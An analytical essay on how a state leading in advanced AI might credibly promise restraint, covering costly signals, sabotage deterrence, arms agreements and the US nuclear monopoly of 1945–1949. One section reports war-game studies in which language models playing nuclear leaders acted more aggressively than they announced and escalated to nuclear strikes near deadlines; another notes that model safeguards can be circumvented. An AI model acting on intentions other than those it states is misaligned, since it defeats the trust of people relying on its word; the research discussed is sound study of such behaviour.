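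| Chance that the advance comes | Chance of restraint needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 60% | 7% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 100% | 44% |

A rival that gives the advance even odds will wait even if it doesn't trust the leader at all. But the trust required rises quickly as the advance becomes more likely, so one leaked test result could make a previously unnecessary promise essential. The leader can reduce the need for trust by being generous early. The figures above assume the rival gets all of the first year's revenue. If it got only half, a rival that gives the advance even odds would need to see an 11% chance of restraint before it would wait.

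The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose everyone knows that the rival's chance of winning will fall by five percentage points a year, from 50% to 10% over eight years. Fighting in the first year is worth 3 to the rival, and fighting in the second is worth 0.45 × 9 − 2, or 2.05. By waiting a year, the rival loses 0.95, which the leader can make up out of the first year's revenue. The leader can do the same every year until the rival would gain nothing from war, so the rival never has to rely on a promise about the distant future.

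The example also assumes that the leader can take everything after its advance. Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this when the rival has nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a state with a weaker army can prevail if it cares more about the issue. Fearon therefore thinks that the prospect of one state reaching advanced AI first does not justify a preventive attack. In the example, if the rival's missiles guaranteed it just 2/9 of the revenue in each later year, it would have no reason to attack, no matter how certain the advance or how aggressive the leader. Countries without nuclear weapons have no such guarantee, but they are also less able to start a preventive war against the United States.

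Trust therefore matters most to a nuclear-armed rival that expects the advance to be close, sudden and powerful enough to defeat its deterrent. Patell and Guest think rivals will probably be much less sure. They might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would last. In that case, American promises would only have to make them somewhat more confident.

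### Power shifts and type shifts

Even modest trust may be hard to earn. Patell and Guest describe two obstacles, which they call the *power shift* and *type shift* problems.

The power shift problem is that the leader makes its promise under one distribution of power and must keep it under another, so its good behaviour before the shift is weak evidence of how it will act afterwards. Penalties can also become less effective. A $100 billion fine would hurt the United States today, but it might hardly matter if AI had made the US economy many times larger.

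The type shift problem is that the government that made the promise may change. In 2003 Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in return for better relations with the United States and Britain. In 2011, under different leaders, both countries joined the bombing campaign that helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been foolish to disarm. Leaders who stay in power can also change their minds once they realise what they could do.

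Patell and Guest calculate how much risk of such a change a rival could tolerate. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it gains its advantage, c the rival's loss from a preventive war, and V the rival's loss if the leader tramples it. The rival waits only if p is no more than c/V. If being trampled would be five times as bad as a preventive war, p can be at most 20%. If the government has a 5% chance of changing each year, the rival could tolerate an advantage four years away but not one five years away, because the longer wait gives the government more time to change.

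This limit applies only if nothing would restrain the newly aggressive government. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise would deter any government.

### Costly signals

A *costly signal* is an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would find it too costly. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which distinguishes costs by when a state incurs them and whether its later conduct affects them.

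| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on training AI models to obey rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The yearly upkeep of an inspection agency | No |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the damage is large enough |
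| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the cost back if it keeps its promise | Valuable assets held by a third country | Yes, if the assets are valuable enough |

Sunk costs cannot make a promise of restraint believable, because an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding preventive war than a restrained one. Suppose the war would leave either leader 2 units worse off, and domination is worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 2 to avoid the war. The aggressive leader would accept up to 12, since peace would spare it the loss of 2 and let it go on to gain the 10. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader from making the promise would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs also fail, because the leader owes them whether or not it attacks.

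Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because the leader's loss comes from breaking the promise. In the game-theory models in Patell and Guest's appendices, both kinds of signal prevent an attack if this loss is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 10 in this example. The rival would still not know whether the leader was restrained or aggressive, but neither kind of leader would find an attack worthwhile.

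Breaking a promise of restraint probably wouldn't damage a country's reputation much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a hostile country, especially if they thought they had benefited. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a dominant state might not need those deals. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, since an American government might prefer growing rich with other countries' goodwill to ruling over them as a tyrant. They doubt that this penalty would be enough to make a pledge believable.

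### Making domination impossible

A leading country could also try to remove its ability to dominate others. Patell and Guest call such measures *foreclosure guarantees*. For example, the United States could build AI that lacked the ability to design new weapons, or AI that refused to use this ability against other countries even on the government's orders. A rival that could verify the guarantee would not have to worry about who won the next election.

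Nobody yet knows how to build such a system. Users can often get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse, and anyone with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can remove that training for little money. AI also already helps to develop newer AI, so each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. But people need to be able to change a model's goals when they turn out to be wrong, and a model built to prevent its makers from changing one rule might also prevent them from correcting its mistakes.

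Ordinary research leaves another gap in a promise of restraint. An AI system that refused to design weapons could still discover a new material or manufacturing method, which the armed forces could then use without AI. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this might also block much research in medicine and engineering.

To rely on a guarantee, a rival would have to check that the models it knows about carry it and that no secret models exist without it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests that inspectors could account for computing power. Because a chip can do only so many calculations a second, inspectors could try to establish what most of a country's advanced chips were doing and reduce the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", to a level that others could accept.

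Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume, are more sceptical of inspection because civilian and military AI are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would have to see many military and commercial secrets. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by running it on separate hardware. This might help a rival count military systems, but it would not help much if the most dangerous inventions came from a civilian research model.

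### What the United States could do in practice

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, some of which the United States could adopt now. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how they want their AI to behave. Developers' own pledges would therefore matter too. The government could make the clause harder to remove by requiring audits, a public procedure for changes, and strict limits on who may use a version of the AI without it. The clause would then resemble a modest form of tying hands, because removing it would take time and attract attention.

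Other measures concern who decides on an attack. Under American law, the president must end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them, but administrations have argued that some air campaigns do not count as hostilities. A 2014 bill to reform these rules would have covered only combat that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled cyber-attack could end within hours and involve no soldiers. Patell and Guest want Congress to require consultation before any first strike, meaning any attack, nuclear or not, that is designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

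They would also close gaps in the rules on covert action. The president can limit reports on such operations to eight senior members of Congress, and in some cases can delay telling even them. Since most American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War were secret, these gaps may matter more to a worried rival than the rules on open war. A similar exemption lets officials brief only a handful of legislators on the Pentagon's Special Access Programs, which protect its most secret weapons. Congress could forbid this exemption for weapons that AI helped design.

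These measures can also alarm a rival, because a government that announces special rules for AI-designed weapons suggests that it expects to have such weapons soon. In the gas-field example, suppose a rival puts the chance of the advance at 50% and the chance of restraint at zero, and decides to wait. The leader then announces a new safeguard, which raises the rival's estimate of the chance of restraint to 10% but also raises its estimate of the chance of the advance to 70%. The chance of exploitation rises from 50% to 63%, and the rival attacks. Patell and Guest recognise this danger but expect the benefits to outweigh it, because such an announcement is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming. It would be safer to adopt the rules early, before anyone has such weapons to hide.

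Stronger measures would put something valuable at risk. In an *escrow* arrangement, the United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. Money is a poor choice because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Computer chips might work better because American companies could use them over the internet for as long as they liked while the chips stayed in a foreign country. The host government could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

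It would be very hard to decide how valuable the chips should be. Chips worth less than the gains from domination would not stop an aggressive government, and Congress would probably refuse to send chips worth more. An aggressive United States might also use its new abilities to recover the chips by force. The host could destroy them as soon as an attack began, which would at least make the United States deal with two opponents at once.

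Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that would automatically disable American data centres if the United States struck first. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. Automatic penalties have a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025. But Iran was much weaker than the countries enforcing them, whereas a penalty on the United States would have to work against the strongest state in the world.

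Few measures are therefore both strong enough to restrain a determined aggressor and realistic for Washington to accept, which is the strongest objection to the proposal. The objection is less serious while rivals are unsure about the advance, because a small increase in trust may then be enough to keep them from attacking.

### Whether a model's restraint would survive pressure

A sovereignty clause is useful only if AI systems keep to it when the stakes are high. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, provides some indirect evidence by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all older than today's best models. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

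On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had chosen. Accidents sometimes turned an action into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible was told it was an accident.

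Nine games had no deadline in the scenario, though they stopped after at most 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Win rates, excluding games that models played against themselves, differed greatly between the two groups.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% (6 of 6) | 33% (2 of 6) | 67% (8 of 12) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% (0 of 4) | 75% (6 of 8) | 50% (6 of 12) |
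| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% (1 of 4) | 38% (3 of 8) | 33% (4 of 12) |

GPT-5.2 was very cautious in games without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of them and lost steadily to opponents that had come to predict it would not escalate. It used these weapons in every game with a deadline. In one such game, it mostly avoided escalation for 18 turns, then chose a series of nuclear strikes on the turn before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack.

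Even then, GPT-5.2 remained somewhat cautious. It described its strikes as limited to military targets and never chose all-out nuclear war, although accidents twice escalated its choices to that level. Payne suspects that training with human feedback made the model avoid escalation unless the pressure became strong enough, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

Claude's conduct more closely resembles the power shift problem. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. An opponent that judged Claude by its early reliability would have badly misjudged its later actions.

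The results are a reason not to rely on a model's calm behaviour in ordinary tests. They are much weaker evidence that a sovereignty clause would fail, because none of the models had one. The game also rewarded aggression, since the side that escalated further gained territory. The models were warned that backing down would bring disaster, and in one scenario they were told to consider "all options". It's unsurprising that no model chose any of the eight available concessions. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, including an imminent nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

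Payne sees GPT-5.2's losses in games without a deadline as support for the realist view that rivals exploit restraint. This is hard to accept because the scoring rule would have penalized a cautious player anyway. The games are even weaker evidence of how states behave. The models had no voters, generals or allies to satisfy, would not die in the war, and had no stake in what happened after the last turn. The two sides were also fairly evenly matched, so neither had to decide what to do with a decisive advantage.

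### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A rival that did not believe the leader's promises could rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which each great power threatens to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. It would do so by secretly sabotaging the training of the project's models or, if that failed, by attacking data centres. Governments would then avoid such projects because they would expect to lose them.

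The great advantage of this approach is that it requires no trust, and it has some precedent. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran did not go to war over it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that sabotage is hard to deter by threatening punishment because a state can often hide its responsibility.

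A rival might therefore choose sabotage where it would not choose war. In the gas-field example, if the advance has even odds and the rival does not trust the leader at all, waiting is worth 3.25 to the rival, slightly more than war. Suppose sabotage halves the chance of the advance but takes 0.5 from the rival's payoff. Even after that loss, its expected payoff rises to 3.875. The rival would prefer to leave the project alone only if it put the chance of restraint above 56%, so a promise credible enough to prevent war might not prevent sabotage.

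In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr objects to relying on such threats. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that a project close to success might finish before the attack came.

Mazarr's most serious objection is that no clear event would mark when a government should act. Cold War nuclear deterrence threatened retaliation after an attack that nobody could have missed, whereas sabotage deterrence requires a government to strike first, based on guesses about a secret model's abilities. Each side would search the other's research for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could start a war.

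Brundage's chapter suggests linking threats to published safety standards as a partial remedy. A breach of a written standard is easier to recognise than a bid for dominance. But the two sides would first have to agree on the standards and let inspectors in, and sabotage deterrence was supposed to make that kind of cooperation unnecessary.

### Agreeing not to build it

Katzke and Futerman want governments to agree not to build superintelligence. In their trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. The trust required depends on what each side thinks victory is worth, as hypothetical payoffs for one government illustrate.

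| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This side races** | 3 | 1 |

With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to hold back too. But if winning the race alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the other side did. The trust dilemma would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone would no longer help.

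The main weakness of the proposal is that real governments may think victory is worth 5. Katzke and Futerman give reasons for a lower figure, such as the danger that people lose control of the AI or that it destroys democracy at home. An official who trusts the country's engineers and constitution may not share these worries. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, makes this pessimistic assumption and models a single round of competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, both sides sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

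Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root also adds growing dangers from misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what people want. An agreement would therefore depend heavily on whether governments came to fear the technology as well as each other. A model of this kind can't establish whether they will, because the modeller has to choose the payoffs.

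### Making an attack less useful

Two RAND proposals are meant to keep the peace without stopping AI development or threatening to sabotage it. In Mazarr's version, *Resilient Equilibrium*, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and invest heavily in networks, infrastructure and an AI industry that could survive an attack. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so the proposal relies mostly on resilience.

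It also relies on gradual progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country a decisive advantage. If so, the gas-field example supports him, because the leader could compensate its rival for a slow decline. But a sudden jump would leave the rival with the original choice between fighting now and getting almost nothing later. Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, which makes such a jump in AI ability easier to imagine, although new weapons would still take time to build.

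Slow progress also has dangers. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of not knowing how capable a rival's AI is would be the most dangerous stage, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. She is mainly concerned with misjudgement, but a sudden jump in power creates a commitment problem. Shortening the period of uncertainty could therefore make preventive war more tempting, unless the openness also gave the rival some protection.

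*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) depends less on a particular forecast. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to "ride out" the arrival of advanced AI whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare countermeasures against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from the Cold War, when measures that protected each side's nuclear forces made the rivalry more stable.

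Protecting the country that is ahead looks less harmless, for the same reason that a missile shield looks aggressive. Data centres that nobody can sabotage would let the United States finish its advance undisturbed, and defences against Chinese weapons would make it safer to threaten China. A Chinese government that distrusted the United States might decide to attack before the work was complete.

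A dominant power's resilience reassures a rival most when the rival is resilient too. If China's missiles, power grid and command networks could survive an American attack, the United States would have less to gain from its advance in AI, just as a guaranteed share of the gas revenue removes the reason for war. A leading state that wanted rivals to believe in its restraint could therefore help them become harder to attack, for instance by telling them about flaws it had found in their power-grid software. The United States would lose some of its advantage with each flaw it disclosed, but a less friendly American government could not undo the repairs that rivals had made.

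## The American nuclear monopoly and the non-use of nuclear weapons

From August 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This period is the closest historical parallel to the opening case, in which only one state has a technology that could transform war.

The United States knew that its nuclear monopoly would end. Offensive realists would therefore expect it to use the monopoly while it lasted to extract concessions from the Soviet Union, or to attack if an attack looked safe. They would also expect it to keep the technology from everyone, including its allies. Defensive realists would expect it to keep the bomb for protection without trying to dominate. Liberal order theorists, for whom 1945 is the best case, would expect it to offer to put the bomb under shared rules and to give a say to the democracies that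 had helped build it. Constructivists would expect little hesitation to use the bomb at first, since no norm against a new weapon could exist yet, and more hesitation as one developed.

### Japan

The United States used the atomic bomb within weeks of first testing it. It destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and much of Nagasaki three days later. Most estimates of the dead by the end of that year lie between 110,000 and 210,000. Officials hoped to end the war quickly, Japan could not retaliate, and no treaty mentioned atomic bombs. American air raids had already burned dozens of Japanese cities. Realists can easily explain why the United States used the bomb, but it did so at the end of a total war, so the case is a poor guide to how a dominant power would act in peacetime.

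President Truman's next decision, on 10 August, is more informative. He barred the armed forces from dropping another bomb without his express permission, although one would have been ready within about ten days. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman had told the cabinet he could not bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people. This private remark suggests a moral motive, but Japan had just offered to surrender, so Truman also had less to gain from a third bomb.

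### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed handing nuclear technology to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. According to a history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, the authority would have owned all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The committee did not think inspectors could police national programmes, so the authority would have run the dangerous plants itself and spread them among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would have revealed its intentions while other governments still had time to respond.

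Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Acheson and Lilienthal had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the American government's scientific information office, explains that Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Moscow objected to three of the terms.

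1. The Soviet Union would lose its veto over punishment, in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority.
2. An international authority would own and run nuclear plants on Soviet territory.
3. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while everyone else had to stop trying to build one.

The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order by having governments ban the bomb and destroy every existing one before working out the controls. Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first and trust a promise about what came next, so both faced a commitment problem.

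At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. Better terms would probably not have saved it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that he approved a Soviet proposal for international inspection in November 1946. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, was certain 40 years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

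The Baruch Plan, in which the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, is weak evidence for liberal theory. Offensive realists have trouble explaining why the United States made the offer at all, but the offer committed it to little unless Moscow accepted. Washington kept making bombs during the talks and tested two in the Pacific. Even if the plan had succeeded, American scientists would have been the only ones who had ever built a bomb. Stronger evidence would be a concession that the United States made before it knew whether other states would reciprocate.

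### How the United States treated Britain

Britain had merged its own bomb project with the American one during the war. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two governments promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and in 1944 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, made it a crime to pass nuclear secrets to any foreign country, including Britain. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. A year later it gave up its right to be consulted about American use of the bomb in return for a little technical information.

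The United States restored close nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had built a hydrogen bomb. As realists predict, the United States shared least with its ally when its lead was greatest, and offered better terms once the Soviet Union was catching up and Britain had something to contribute. The secrecy of the wartime agreements weakens the realist explanation, because most members of Congress who voted for the act that had ended cooperation did not know they were breaking a promise.

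This is an awkward case for liberal order theorists. Britain was a democracy and the closest American ally, and it had plenty of access to officials in Washington. In the same years, the United States was giving its allies a say in trade and defence but almost no say over its most powerful technology.

### Calls for preventive war

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how some American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could attack the United States. In 1947 a board that had evaluated the Pacific nuclear tests, led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that the country must revise its definition of aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these paragraphs for President Truman's attention. Some civilians made similar arguments, including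 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested that the West threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear weapons.

The most open calls for preventive war came in the summer of 1950, when the monopoly was over but the Soviet Union still had very few bombs. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. The strategist Bernard Brodie later called supporters of preventive war a very small but earnest minority. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review roundtable, the historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse was much stronger than many scholars believe.

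Truman called preventive war the weapon of dictators in a September 1950 broadcast, according to *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950), a report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle. He wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. But a government with few usable bombs also has practical reasons to oppose preventive war.

### How much the monopoly allowed

The official totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals.

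| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

On either count, the United States had far fewer bombs than its officers thought they needed. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, that in September 1945 the army's air planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. Planners thought about 400 would defeat the Soviet Union, according to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002). When Truman learned the size of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", someone in the room recalled.

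The bombs were also hard to use. A trained team needed about two days to assemble one, and most of the wartime teams had gone home. According to Jacob Battle, only 22 bombers could carry atomic weapons in 1947, and the command that flew them had no access to the bombs, which a civilian commission kept. At the start of 1948 there were 32 such bombers but only six fully qualified crews. In 1947 the air force ordered 101 ordinary bombers to make a practice attack on New York, and 30 never took off. In a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, two-thirds of the simulated bombs fell more than 7,000 feet from the target, too far to do it much harm.

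Based on these exercises, a rough estimate is that 12 of the 50 bombs available in 1948 would have landed within 7,000 feet of their targets. This assumes that 70% of the aircraft took off, a third of their bombs landed that close, and Soviet fighters shot down none of the aircraft. The war plan approved in January 1949 called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities.

Even a successful attack might not have won the war. Gentile reports that in May 1949 a secret military study, the Harmon Report, estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but might also unite the population and make it more willing to fight. According to the historian David Holloway, American planners then assumed in their main war plan that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun most of Western Europe.

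But the United States could make threats with a small arsenal, because few people knew how small it was. As late as 1949, Senator McMahon complained that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs or 500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Washington bluffed once, in a mild way, after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. It sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Hiroshima and left newspapers to guess whether they could carry atomic bombs, which these planes could not do. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

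### Which reasons kept the bomb unused

Until about 1948, the United States did not use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union mainly because an attack would have gained too little. Damaging a dozen cities would not have made the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet Union had no bomb, but it could still deter an attack because its army could have seized Western Europe in response.

Rules and institutions had a smaller effect, and no rule bound Truman. In May 1948 he asked for a war plan without atomic bombs, because he thought that governments might outlaw them before the plan was needed or that the American people might not permit their use "for aggressive purposes". His defence secretary told the Joint Chiefs to ignore the request. In September the National Security Council, the president's main advisory body on defence, told the armed forces to plan for atomic war and left the decision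 to use the bombs to the president.

Private records also contain evidence of moral reluctance. In July 1948 Truman told Lilienthal, by then head of the civilian commission that kept the bombs, that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, states that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements. It also rejects a surprise attack because the attack would probably not make Moscow surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant. Since the practical and ideological reasons both favored restraint, nobody can tell from this document which made the difference. The monopoly years as a whole do not clearly support either theory.

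The years just after the monopoly are a better test of self-restraint. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many, with few aircraft that could reach American cities. President Eisenhower wrote privately that year that the country might one day have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954. By then, a lack of bombs alone could not explain this decision. Fear for Western Europe played a part, and so did the problem of what to do with a ruined country stretching to the Pacific, which Eisenhower raised with senior officers. This is some evidence against Mearsheimer, who expects a state to take a fading chance of dominance if the risk is acceptable. Realists can reply that the risk of a few Soviet bombs on London or Paris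 was unacceptable.

### Deterrence, taboo or reputation

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and scholars explain this in three main ways.

The simplest explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is deterrence. It explains restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, which could destroy each other from the 1960s onwards, better than it explains restraint in wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States fought North Vietnam for years and lost without using nuclear weapons, as did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Fear of a wider war can explain some of this restraint, because North Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers. It explains much less about the 1991 war against Iraq, which had no nuclear-armed backer that would have fought for it.

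In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition on first use developed after 1945, partly through protests and diplomacy at the United Nations, until American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as unlike any others. Some of the best evidence comes from leaders who resented the taboo. At a meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They would hardly have said this if the taboo had not constrained them. Tannenwald also points out that countries without the bomb have attacked countries that had it, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, evidently without expecting a nuclear reply.

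In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul calls non-use a "tradition", a more modest term than "taboo". A taboo makes an act close to unthinkable, whereas leaders keep to a tradition partly because breaking it would harm their interests. In Paul's account, a government that used the bomb against a weak country would damage its reputation and set a precedent that other nuclear states might follow. The consequences of being the first to break the tradition become more serious with each year of non-use, though a government could still decide to accept them in an emergency.

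The difference matters for a dominant power. A leader who finds an act unthinkable will still find it unthinkable after every rival has fallen behind. But a decisive strategic advantage would weaken a leader's worries about reputation and precedent, because the leader would need less cooperation from other states and have less reason to fear that somebody could copy the act.

The explanations are hard to separate in practice, because breaking a strong taboo damages a country's reputation. Some cases also fit the idea that the United States had nothing to gain militarily from using nuclear weapons. In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would do little good in Vietnam, where the enemy offered few large targets. In 1991 American forces defeated Iraq easily with conventional weapons.

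### What Americans say about using the bomb

Political scientists have tried to separate these motives with survey experiments, in which people read slightly different versions of an imaginary crisis. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had YouGov survey a representative sample of several hundred American adults. In the scenario, al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, and the United States could attack it with nuclear or conventional missiles. A nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success in every version, while the chance for a conventional strike was 90%, 70% or 45%. Expected civilian deaths were the same for both kinds of strike.

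When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to work, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about 51% did. Many of those who opposed it feared setting a precedent that others might use against the United States or its allies. This concern about precedent fits Paul's account of a tradition of non-use better than Tannenwald's account of a nuclear taboo.

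In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino reported an experiment closer to the choice of 1945. YouGov again recruited a representative sample of several hundred Americans. They read that Iran had attacked an American warship, and that the United States had invaded but was making slow progress. American forces could either march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

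| Type of attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

With 100,000 deaths in both cases, support for the nuclear attack was 11 percentage points lower than for the conventional one, which suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons, though the aversion was much weaker than a taboo should be. A difference of this size is also uncertain because only part of the sample read each version.

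Later studies produced mixed results. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They found that most Americans thought it wrong to target civilians, and that answers depended a good deal on how researchers structured the questions. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that support for a nuclear strike fell when people read a vivid description of what it would do. However, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found considerable support for militarily useful nuclear strikes in all four.

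A more basic problem with the surveys is that voters do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly (2018) examined the records of 26 war games that the American government held between 1958 and 1972, with officials and military officers as players. The players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. War games are not real wars either, but these players came from the group that would have advised a president. The surveys therefore mainly show that the public might not stop a leader who wanted to use the bomb, and are weaker evidence about whether leaders want to use it.

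### Whether nuclear weapons help states to coerce

A state can benefit from a weapon without firing it. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann ask whether nuclear states' threats are more effective. They study *compellence*, which means forcing another state to change its behavior or give something up, whereas deterrence means persuading it not to act. Their main data cover about 210 military threats of this kind between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats by other states about 32%.

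Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking territory, and that a state that used them when its survival was not at stake would face too much condemnation and future danger. The state being threatened knows this and refuses the demand. Their argument fits the years of the American monopoly, when the bomb did not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe or stop the Berlin blockade.

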